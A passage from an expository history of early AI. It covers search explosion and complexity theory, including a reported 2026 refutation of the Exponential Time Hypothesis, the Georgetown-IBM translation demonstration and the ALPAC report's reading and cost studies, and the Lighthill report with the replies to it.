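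However, the program still has to decide which statements to combine. Ten statements make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Not every pair can be combined, but each successful combination adds a new statement that may combine with others. Many of the new statements are true but useless. For example, given the axiom that anything below a block is also below everything on top of that block, a stack of ten blocks yields 45 facts about what is below what, even if the question concerns only two of the blocks.

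This meant that adding axioms greatly increased the computation needed to find a proof. A person can usually ignore an irrelevant fact, but a resolution program had no general way to tell which axioms were irrelevant. Researchers found in the late 1960s that their provers could handle short problems with a few well-chosen axioms, but usually could not prove theorems involving more than a few dozen facts. This was a serious problem for anyone who hoped to produce common sense by giving a general prover thousands of facts about the world.

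### The limits of perceptrons

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* gave a separate proof that success on small problems need not carry over to large ones. A perceptron is a simple neural network in which many detectors each respond to part of an image. The network adds up their weighted outputs and returns yes if the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the perceptron must detect whether an image contains an odd number of black points. If the image has only two points, with one detector for each, either black point alone must push the total over the threshold. Two black points then push it further over, even though two is an even number. Minsky and Papert proved that for an image of any size, at least one detector must take input from all the points. They also proved that detecting whether a figure is all in one piece requires detectors that take input from more and more points as the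 image grows.

The limit here is on what the network can represent, so faster computers or more training would not help. The proofs apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Networks with several layers can distinguish odd from even, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train them.

### What researchers knew, and when

Shannon published his figures seven years before Simon made his ten-year predictions. The forecasters understood that exhaustive search was hopeless, and Newell and Simon offered heuristic search as the remedy. Shannon himself was not pessimistic either, and in the same paper he listed machines for translation and for logical deduction among "possible developments in the immediate future".

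Researchers lacked a theory of which problems would yield to a cleverer method. Davis could see in 1954 that his arithmetic program was slow, but he could not know whether the procedure, the program or the computer was to blame. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin settled the question twenty years later by proving that every procedure for that kind of arithmetic takes worse than exponential time on some statements. Davis and Putnam believed in 1960 that their method "does not ordinarily lead to exponentiation". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially long proofs even for some simple formulas, such as those stating that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes.

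In 1971, Stephen Cook published the main theoretical advance, a result about satisfiability, the problem of whether any combination of truth values makes a logical formula true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each is satisfied by any one of up to three alternatives, such as "A, or B, or not C". With n variables there are $2^n$ combinations, but checking any one of them is quick.

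NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Cook showed that every problem in NP can be translated quickly into satisfiability, and Leonid Levin independently found a similar result. A quick method for 3-SAT would therefore give a quick method for every problem in NP. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, many of them about scheduling, packing and routing, are also NP-complete.

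P versus NP is the question of whether quick methods for these problems exist. *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes*, a survey, calls it arguably the most important question in computer science. Cook and Karp left it open, but they showed that a quick method for any one of a large family of problems would give quick methods for all of them. This made a quick method seem unlikely, since specialists had already looked for one on many of these problems without success.

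An observer in 1967 could calculate how large a search was, but had no theory for predicting whether good rules of thumb would make it manageable. By 1973 an observer could also learn that many practical problems were as hard as 3-SAT, although the difficulty of 3-SAT itself was still an educated guess.

### How later programs searched less

The size of the search doesn't by itself rule out good chess, because people face the same explosion of possibilities as machines. A chess master has $10^{120}$ possible continuations at the start of a game and still plays well. Shannon described how players follow a limited number of lines until the position settles down and then judge the result, and he noted that "the stronger the player the better his evaluations".

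The extreme case is Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from piles, because the right piece of knowledge reduces the search to a single step. Shannon pointed out that a player can judge any position without looking ahead. The player writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three. A machine that played perfect Nim already existed in 1950.

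Nobody has a formula like this for chess, but an approximate one is easy to write. Shannon suggested counting a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, with small adjustments for features such as weak pawns. A program can then look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program.

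Shannon illustrated this with three possible moves and three replies to each. The worst outcomes after the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the program picks the first move. A later shortcut, called alpha-beta, avoids some of this work without changing the chosen move. After calculating that the first move guarantees +1, the program can reject the second move without scoring all its replies. If it scores the reply worth −7 first, it can skip the other two. In the best case it scores five of the nine positions. With good guesses about which replies to try first, alpha-beta cuts a deep search from about $b^d$ positions to about $b^{d/2}$. In chess, this is like having about six options per step instead of 35.

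Early chess programmers mostly preferred programs that examined only promising moves, at the risk of missing something important. According to *Claude Shannon*, an article on a chess-programming site, this approach was the most popular until the 1970s, when programs that examined every move had enough computing power and good enough algorithms to overtake it. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. That is enough to look about seven steps ahead by exhaustive search, or up to about 14 if alpha-beta pruning works perfectly. Brute force succeeded in chess because even a crude score of a position is quite informative, and looking several more steps ahead corrects most of its mistakes.

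Go was harder because a typical position has around 250 legal moves and there is no simple way to count who is ahead. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. One neural network suggested plausible moves and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. The program learned both skills from human games and from playing against itself. Samuel's checkers program had also learned to judge positions through play. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

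The argument is also limited because NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the satisfiability formulas that engineers want to solve are often much easier. Since the 1990s, programs that descend from Davis and Putnam's work have solved many formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, for example to check the designs of computer chips. When such a program reaches a dead end, it identifies the few choices that caused the conflict and adds a condition that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. Some formulas are still too hard for these programs. Among random 3-SAT formulas, the hardest seem to be those with about 4.3 conditions per variable. Formulas with far fewer conditions almost always have a solution, and those with far more almost never do.

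Even the blocks puzzle is easier than the table above suggests. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a version of the puzzle in which the number of arrangements grows factorially with the number of blocks, but the length of the shortest solution grows only about linearly. A decent plan is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which moves no block more than twice.

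In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux report planning for ten thousand blocks in under a second. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and their program for that works well on up to about 150 blocks. They began this work in 1994 and were surprised that nobody had investigated the domain in depth until recently, although it had been the most common example in AI planning since the 1960s. *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) examines which instances are hard or easy and identifies the structure that a planning program must exploit.

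A huge number of possibilities was therefore a poor warning sign by itself, since chess and Go, which machines mastered, had it too, as did blocks problems that a simple rule can solve. A more useful warning sign would have been the lack of a quick and fairly reliable way for a program to tell that it was getting closer to a solution. Chess programs could count pieces, but a resolution prover with hundreds of axioms had nothing comparable, and the General Problem Solver had it only when a person supplied it.

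An observer in the 1960s could also have asked how a program's running time grew with the size of the problem. If each extra axiom or block multiplied the time, a forecast of success on much larger problems depended on ideas that nobody had yet had. Researchers did find such ideas for chess, but decades after Simon and Newell's deadline.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, now known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on formulas with n variables. If it holds, better algorithms can slow the exponential growth but never eliminate it. The evidence fitted this for a long time. In August 2026 the best proven bound was about $1.307^n$, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*,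 an entry in an online list of open problems. For 100 variables, that means roughly $4 \times 10^{11}$ steps, ignoring constant factors, instead of the $10^{30}$ needed to try every assignment.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own soon afterwards. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. In $2^{o(n)}$, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians soon found simpler arguments. John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had the main ideas but used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

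In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the formula's size, it is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the fraction would still be 1 at 65,536 variables. It would fall to a half only at $2^{256}$ variables, a number with 78 digits.

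The real algorithm needs even larger formulas before it saves any work. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the choices in OpenAI's paper that the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula). That number has 39,457 digits. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the new algorithm therefore does only what a programmer could have done in 1960 by trying every combination, so in this form it won't help anyone solve a scheduling problem faster.

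The refutation matters more to theory, because researchers had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, if ETH were true, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points would take time exponential in n. Results like this, and those that relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

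The result also does not extend to NP problems in general. The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still take roughly $2^n$ time. Cook's theorem gives a translation of the problem into 3-SAT, but the translation adds too many variables. If n cities became $n^2$ variables, for instance, an algorithm only slightly better than $2^{n^2}$ would not help. Fortnow writes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a far faster method for 3-SAT, and that OpenAI's result does not "get close". The refutation does not make chess or general theorem proving easier either.

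The programs of the 1960s were slow whether or not a better algorithm existed. But specialists had relied on ETH for a quarter of a century, and it was wrong, which is a reason not to treat the combinatorial explosion as proof that no future method can work. P versus NP is still open, so nobody has proved that 3-SAT, or any other NP-complete problem, can't be solved quickly.

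## Machine translation from the 1954 demonstration to the ALPAC report

Nobody used the General Problem Solver or SHRDLU for daily work, so outsiders had to judge them from their builders' papers. Machine translation is the only case from the period in which a demonstration led to a working service and outsiders then measured its results. Ten years after the 1954 demonstration, a US Air Force centre was translating 100,000 words of Russian a day, and a government committee was collecting figures on how well people understood the output and what it cost.

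### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One translation read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials, ran the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. The linguist Paul Garvin wrote the rules and Peter Sheridan programmed them. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, used their later accounts to reconstruct how the program worked.

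The dictionary held 250 Russian words, stems and endings. Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three codes. The first code determined which of six rules the program applied, and the rules for neighbouring entries checked the other two. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Under its rule, the program checked the next entry and chose "angle" if it was the ending *-a* or "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule swapped two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general". None of the rules analysed a sentence into subject, verb and object.

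Most of the sixty or so sentences were about chemistry, and many followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare ammonite out of saltpeter." Hutchins concludes that the program could have translated more sentences of this kind if Garvin had added words to the dictionary. The general sentences, which the journalists preferred, depended on codes that Garvin had designed for them. For example, the verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose by checking a code on the noun before it. Garvin had marked "Vladimir" for "appears" and "law" for "constitutes", so the program produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation." Russian uses the same verb to say that somebody is the director, but with these codes the program would have used "appears" in such a sentence about Vladimir.

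The sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. The demonstration was tailored to the program but not fraudulent, since the program did produce the translations from its rules.

The story made the front page of the *New York Times*. Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important fields of several languages. He thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. But he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and every newspaper report mentioned its small scale. Few reporters repeated a more worrying detail from IBM's press release, that even this fragment of two languages had taken two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile.

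Other researchers disliked the publicity and suspected that the computer had simply stored whole sentences. But Dostert had wanted to attract money, and eventually he did. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) dates official support to June 1956, by which time Soviet researchers had also taken up the idea. *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) lists grants to Georgetown that add up to about $1.7 million, most of it from the CIA.

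With the first grant, Dostert assembled a team of more than twenty. They studied the coding of the 1954 program for a few months and then abandoned it. An official deciding on the next grant could have learned by asking that the new system was not an enlargement of the one in the newspapers, so the demonstration was hardly evidence for the new system.

### Bar-Hillel's warning and his proof

MIT hired the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1951 to study the prospects for machine translation, and he organised the first conference on it. In late 1958 he visited nearly all the American groups working on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that worldwide spending had grown from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958, and he thought many of the people spending it were under an illusion.

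Researchers had quickly produced output that an expert reader could make sense of, and many concluded that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel replied that the problems they had solved were "just the simplest ones", an early statement of what critics later called the first-step fallacy.

Bar-Hillel supported this with arithmetic in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A Russian sentence of twenty words may have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, because many of the words have several equivalents. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each. Only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings remain, so the job looks almost finished, but the available methods have already failed on those four words. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%.

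His best-known example is a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. When a sentence puts a toy box in a pen, readers choose the enclosure without thinking, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Nearby words aren't enough to determine the meaning. A program that chose the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appeared near "pen" would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen."

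When colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked, Bar-Hillel answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even that would not be enough, because people also infer new facts as they need them. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine.

Bar-Hillel drew two conclusions from this. One was that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future and sponsors should stop waiting for it. This was sound, because nobody in 1960 had a workable plan for supplying the knowledge, and Winograd was still describing the same obstacle in 1974.

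Bar-Hillel also concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in the story. Later systems have proved him wrong. A current language model translates the sentence into French with *parc* (playpen) rather than *stylo* (writing pen). He was right that the sentence requires knowledge about the world, but he assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down, whereas today's systems learn it from enormous amounts of text. He came close to this idea elsewhere in the survey, where he wrote that machines unable to learn would never consistently translate well. But he also warned researchers against expecting much from statistics, the approach that later succeeded.

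He was more hopeful about machines working with human editors, and thought commercial centres that combined the two had a serious chance within a few years. He wanted the machine to leave doubtful words open for the editor. A program that always printed its most likely guess would produce poor translations in a "misleading and soothing disguise", because readers would have little reason to suspect the errors.

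The survey also gives two ways to test a claim of success. Outsiders can choose a large and varied set of texts and compare the output with a qualified translator's work, or the developers can publish the whole program. One Georgetown group, under Ariadne Lukjanow, claimed fully automatic translation of Russian chemistry without either test. At its demonstration, the group had already prepared most of the text for the machine, and the quality dropped on a passage that it had only partly prepared. Lukjanow later founded a company. Hutchins recounts that in 1961 the company showed excellent translations from *Pravda* at a conference in England but refused every request to try another Russian text. Even without knowing any linguistics, the audience could infer that the system probably could not translate unprepared text well.

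### How well people could read the output

In October 1963 the National Science Foundation, also acting for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked for independent advice. The resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, were former machine translation researchers who had grown disillusioned with its progress.

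ALPAC drew on a 1965 study by Orr and Small of the American Institutes for Research. They tested readers on three English versions of Russian scientific documents: a human translation, raw output from the Air Force system, and the same output after post-editing (correction by a human translator). The table compares readers of the two machine versions with readers of the human translation.

| Subject and version | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
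|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Raw machine output was clearly worse than a human translation, though far from useless. Surprisingly, post-editing recovered almost none of the lost comprehension (last row). ALPAC neither explains this nor gives the number of readers, so the result could be peculiar to the sample.

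The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran a second, more detailed experiment. He used six translations, three human and three mechanical, of each of 144 sentences from a Russian book on machines and thought. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated the translations for intelligibility without knowing which were mechanical, and no student saw the same sentence twice. On the nine-point scale, 9 meant that a sentence read like ordinary text and 5 meant that its general idea became clear only after considerable study. The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. Eighteen people who could read scientific Russian ranked the translations in much the same way.

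Carroll's students rated sentences in random order, without the context that helps a reader through a bad passage. They also timed themselves, counting both reading and rating. Both points matter for the cost calculation below, because ALPAC's estimate that raw output takes twice as long to read came from this experiment.

### Whether post-editing saved time

The Air Force centre, at Wright-Patterson base in Ohio, became fully operational in February 1964. Its staff of 43 included the post-editors. The computer translated about 7,600 words an hour, but a document took 109 days on average, or 44 days if it had high priority, because of post-editing, production and the queues between the many steps. Outside contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every thousand words, or about 75 days for an average document of 8,000 words. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government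 agency that sent work to freelance specialists, promised 50 pages in 15 days.

To see what post-editing involved, ALPAC sent 23 translators two passages from the book that Carroll had used. They translated one from scratch and corrected a machine translation of the other. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Eleven were slower at post-editing and twelve were faster.

The four fastest translators produced 34% less when they switched to post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Good translators had to undo the machine's syntax before they could write a decent sentence, whereas weaker ones got some help, especially with technical terms. ALPAC called its conclusions tentative because the sample was small. Each translator also worked on two different passages, so differences in difficulty may have affected the comparison. Still, machine output that saves the average translator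 no time is not worth much, and the Air Force also had to pay to produce it.

### What a translation cost

ALPAC took most of its cost figures from a study of the Air Force centre by the consultants Arthur D. Little. The figures differ in what they include, and JPRS charged by the English word while the others counted Russian words. A thousand Russian words make about 1,350 English ones, so JPRS's price of $16 per thousand English words is equivalent to about $21.60 per thousand Russian words.

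| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Leaves out overhead |
| Air Force machine, post-edited | $36 | Leaves out overhead and the purchase cost of equipment |
| Air Force contractors | $33 | Includes the contractor's overhead |
| JPRS | $21.60 | Includes overhead |

The machine therefore cost slightly less than the Air Force's own translators and more than all the others, even with some of its costs left out. In one appendix, ALPAC wrote that JPRS could do the work for less than half the price. ALPAC seems to have compared $16 with $36 without converting the units. After conversion, the JPRS price is $21.60, which is 60% of $36. The claim would still hold if the omitted machine costs came to more than about $7 per thousand words, which is possible. However, 40% of the machine figure went on assembling the final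 document with its illustrations and equations, and the breakdown of the JPRS price has no separate item for that, so the two products may not have been quite the same.

The breakdown also shows why faster computers would not have rescued the service. Post-editing made up 31% of the $36, and running the machine cost only $3.21. If computing had been free, the total would have fallen to about $33, which is what a contractor charged. Victor Yngve, who led the MIT group, told ALPAC that fully automatic translation would become economical, if it was possible at all, because computers were improving so quickly. That was reasonable for a system without editors, but as long as people had to correct the output, the cost per useful result depended mainly on their wages.

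The obvious alternative was to skip the editing and let readers struggle. Raw output cost only $7.63 per thousand words, but it used up the time of every person who read it. ALPAC wrote the saving per thousand words as

$$S = C_H - C_M - WN(T_M - T_H)$$

Here $C_H$ and $C_M$ are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and $T_M$ and $T_H$ are the hours needed to read a thousand words of each. ALPAC used the JPRS price, $10 an hour for the reader, and reading times of 0.16 and 0.08 hours. This gives

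$$S = 21.60 - 7.63 - 0.80N$$

There is a saving of 37 cents with 17 readers and a loss of 43 cents with 18. Later accounts often round this threshold to 20 readers.

This result is uncertain. The costs are for Russian words but the reading times are for English words, and correcting this lowers the break-even point to about 13 readers. The assumption that raw output is 100% slower to read matters much more. Orr and Small, who tested people on documents, found it 21% slower, which would raise the break-even point to about 62 readers. One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations, so human translation would still have been cheaper if at least 62 of those copies were read. ALPAC did not know whether they were, and elsewhere in its report it worried about translations that nobody read. The formula also leaves out the cost of misunderstandings, and including it would favour the human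 translator.

ALPAC saw value in some uses of computers. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text, in order of appearance. In a trial with only four translators, those without the glossary needed 66% more time on average, and those with it made a third fewer errors. Machine translation had failed by the same standard, time and errors per finished page. The agency put the glossary system into operation in 1965.

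### ALPAC's conclusions and its critics

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It did not call the goal impossible, and quoted Yngve's conviction that researchers would reach it one day. It also found little need for machine translation. JPRS had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month.

To show the state of the art, ALPAC printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One called the guinea pigs "maritime piglets", a literal rendering of their Russian name. Two others translated the Russian word for onion, which also means bow, as "onion/bow", leaving the reader to choose. ALPAC compared these translations with sentences from the 1954 system and observed that the older sentences were easier to read.

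Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw. Two of the four systems were still experimental prototypes, and all four were translating ordinary, unprepared text, whereas the 1954 system had been built around the sentences it translated. He is right that the comparison can't show that the field had gone backwards. But it does support ALPAC's lesson that early results on "simple, or selected" text had been "deceptively encouraging". The reading tests and the costs do not depend on the comparison.

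Pierce made the same point more generally in a statement that accompanied the published report. He wrote that "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive" and that researchers could meet the real problems only with grammars and dictionaries above a certain size. He was arguing for more money, $2.5 to $3 million a year, for the computer study of language. The statement dates from July 1966, about two years before Winograd began SHRDLU.

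Hutchins's second objection is that ALPAC considered only the needs of American scientists and officials reading Russian. English was already the main language of science, so they needed translation less than almost anyone else. A company selling in six countries, or a European institution with four official languages, might have reached a different conclusion. Even in the United States, 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had a Georgetown system, regularly used unedited translations and were satisfied with them, mainly because they arrived quickly. ALPAC therefore had much weaker grounds for finding that nobody needed machine translation than for finding that the existing systems were poor.

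The third objection is to ALPAC's statement that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years. Hutchins points out that this included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, nearly $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and large military sums without named recipients. Much of the Air Force money probably went on computer equipment. He puts the real figure nearer $12 or $13 million. That is still about as much as the government spent on all its translation in a year, so the correction does not change the verdict that the return was poor.

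### What happened to the funding

Hutchins writes that ALPAC ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and persuaded the public that machine translation was hopeless. For years afterwards, he says, it was almost shameful to be interested in the subject. But the cuts were less sudden than this suggests. Government-backed projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, Georgetown had received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project had ended in 1964. Two other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

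Spending by the Air Force, the largest sponsor, gave no clear signal beforehand. Its support for research fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then jumped to more than $2 million in 1964, the year ALPAC began its work. Anyone who judged progress by funding would have been most confident that year.

Some researchers remained confident even after the report. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, predicted freely usable machine translation within four to five years, thirteen years after Dostert had estimated three to five.

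ALPAC's near-term forecast was the better one, but a system with poor output in 1964 could still have a future. One of the two prototypes ALPAC sampled was a forerunner of Systran, which the Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission bought in 1976. Research also continued in Europe and Japan. From around 1990, researchers increasingly replaced hand-written rules with statistics from large collections of translated text, and in the 2010s they turned to neural networks.

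### Machine translation in 2025–26

People now routinely use machine translation for free on their phones, mostly without an editor, and general-purpose language models can translate too. The field has succeeded by ALPAC's own definition of machine translation, which was producing useful text without human editing.

How close machine translation comes to a good human translator depends on the text and the languages. The Conference on Machine Translation compares the leading systems every year. Its 2024 findings were titled *The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet* (LLM stands for large language model), according to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026). *Pearmut* (2026) lists the 2025 findings, whose title includes the phrase "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". This is a milder version of ALPAC's complaint about selected text,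 and it has a different cause. In 1954 the builders picked sentences that their system could manage, whereas the conference organisers now have trouble finding texts hard enough to show differences between the systems.

Measurement is also still difficult. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked that year's entries with automatic scores, but warned that the scores might favour systems that produce several translations and use a similar score to pick one. They left the official ranking to human judges, whom they considered more reliable. But the judges have a harder task than Carroll's students, who could spot a machine's sentence by its mangled syntax. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) finds that people and models both struggle to annotate translation quality. Bar-Hillel's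 worry about fluent but wrong output applies better to these systems than to any he saw.

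## The Lighthill report and the replies to it

ALPAC had ordered reading tests and collected prices to judge machine translation. Six years later the British mathematician James Lighthill judged the whole of AI without measuring anything. His report is still useful evidence about the boom because he was an able scientist with no career in AI, and because the people he criticised answered him in print.

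### Who asked for the report, and how Lighthill wrote it

Brian Flowers chaired the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh was pressing for a PDP-10, the American computer that most US AI laboratories used. Flowers wrote to Lighthill in September 1971.

Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, best known for his work on fluids and the noise that moving air makes. He set out to describe how AI looked to a lay person who had spent two months reading, talking and corresponding about it. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, reconstructed the work from Lighthill's private papers and found that Lighthill charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. Lighthill finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey with four replies the next year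 as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill's survey was less independent than it looked. Agar shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls "quite a strong" one. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was tightly coupled to practical problems. A reviewer who believed this was likely to mark down research that had no application, whatever he read for the survey.

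The council's own Computing Science Committee also published a review, in June 1972, that singled out machine intelligence for more support. According to Donald Michie's *Comments on Martin Lam's article* (1990), Flowers had read a draft of this review when he commissioned Lighthill's on a personal basis. Michie led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had a lot to lose, but the committee's review is a matter of record. An official could therefore have read both reviews within about a month, one by computing specialists who wanted to expand the field and the other by a mathematician who doubted that it was a single field.

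Lighthill thanked about fifty people by name. Michie complained that Lighthill had listed McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans only because he had read their work, and had never asked for their views. This was a serious gap, since by Michie's estimate the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Lighthill also named authors without citing particular papers, so readers could not easily check his judgements. He acknowledged these limits and called the report a "highly personal view".

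### Lighthill's argument

Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, uses computers to replace people at specific tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, builds models of how brains and minds work and compares them with experiments.
- B stands for both "bridge" and "building robots". A robot, in Lighthill's sense, imitates some human abilities without doing a useful job, so he included chess programs and SHRDLU.

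Michie had drawn a similar map for the council in the 1960s. It was shaped like a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his categories from this map, directly or indirectly.

Lighthill first separated automation from brain research. He argued that automation has more in common with control engineering and ordinary computing, and brain research with biology and psychology, than the two have with each other. If AI consisted only of these two, the council could fund them separately, so the case for a single field depended on category B, the work meant to connect them.

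He then compared the results in A with what engineers had achieved by conventional methods. For example, a British company had used such methods to build an automatic landing system that was safer than human pilots. AI researchers had hoped for something more general, but Lighthill found that their general methods, such as theorem provers working from axioms, had run into the combinatorial explosion. The programs that succeeded had a lot of knowledge about one subject built in. His best example was DENDRAL, which works out a chemical's structure from laboratory measurements. He attributed its success to a very careful study of the chemistry.

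Lighthill argued that if a program works because people have written their own experience into it as heuristics, the intelligence is theirs. In chess, people had devised the formula for scoring positions, and the computer contributed speed and reliability. After 25 years of work, the best programs played about as well as a good English county club player, and masters beat them easily.

Lighthill found the same pattern in B, with worse results. Robots that combined a camera with a mechanical hand needed a lot of computing time just to tell everyday objects apart. Programs that solved problems on an imaginary table top did well when their programmers had given them enough knowledge. General problem-solvers had always disappointed on real problems, and he concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

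In 1972 respected scientists were still writing to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare these predictions with how earlier ones had turned out.

SHRDLU was the obvious objection to Lighthill's argument, because it had revived some researchers' hopes for a unified field. Lighthill admired it and discussed it in a postscript. But a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to block any much wider subject. He offered no calculation to support this, and Winograd worried more about the knowledge a program would need than about search time. Still, nobody extended SHRDLU's methods to everyday subjects, so Lighthill's prediction was sound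 even if his reason for it was incomplete.

### Whether basic AI had aims of its own

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest of the published replies. He proposed that B should stand for "basic". Researchers in B wanted to know what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour and what principles those mechanisms share. They didn't need to care whether a mechanism was economical, as an engineer would, or whether brains used it, as a biologist would. Lighthill had judged B by what it contributed to the other two categories and had given no reason for denying that it was a science in its own right.

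Sutherland also defended research on robots. Lighthill had speculated that men built them to compensate for being unable to give birth, and Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work. A robot has to take its input from the real world, which stops researchers from quietly doing part of the program's work themselves. Researchers had not realised how messy most images are until they pointed cameras at real objects. They could not have learned this from ANALOGY, because its author typed in each figure by hand.

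In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy made a more precise case for basic research. He argued that the steps needed to solve a problem depend more on the problem than on who is solving it. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Researchers can therefore study looking ahead, or splitting a problem into parts, without studying brains or products. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test theories. The science of aerodynamics, rather than the wind tunnel, is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight.

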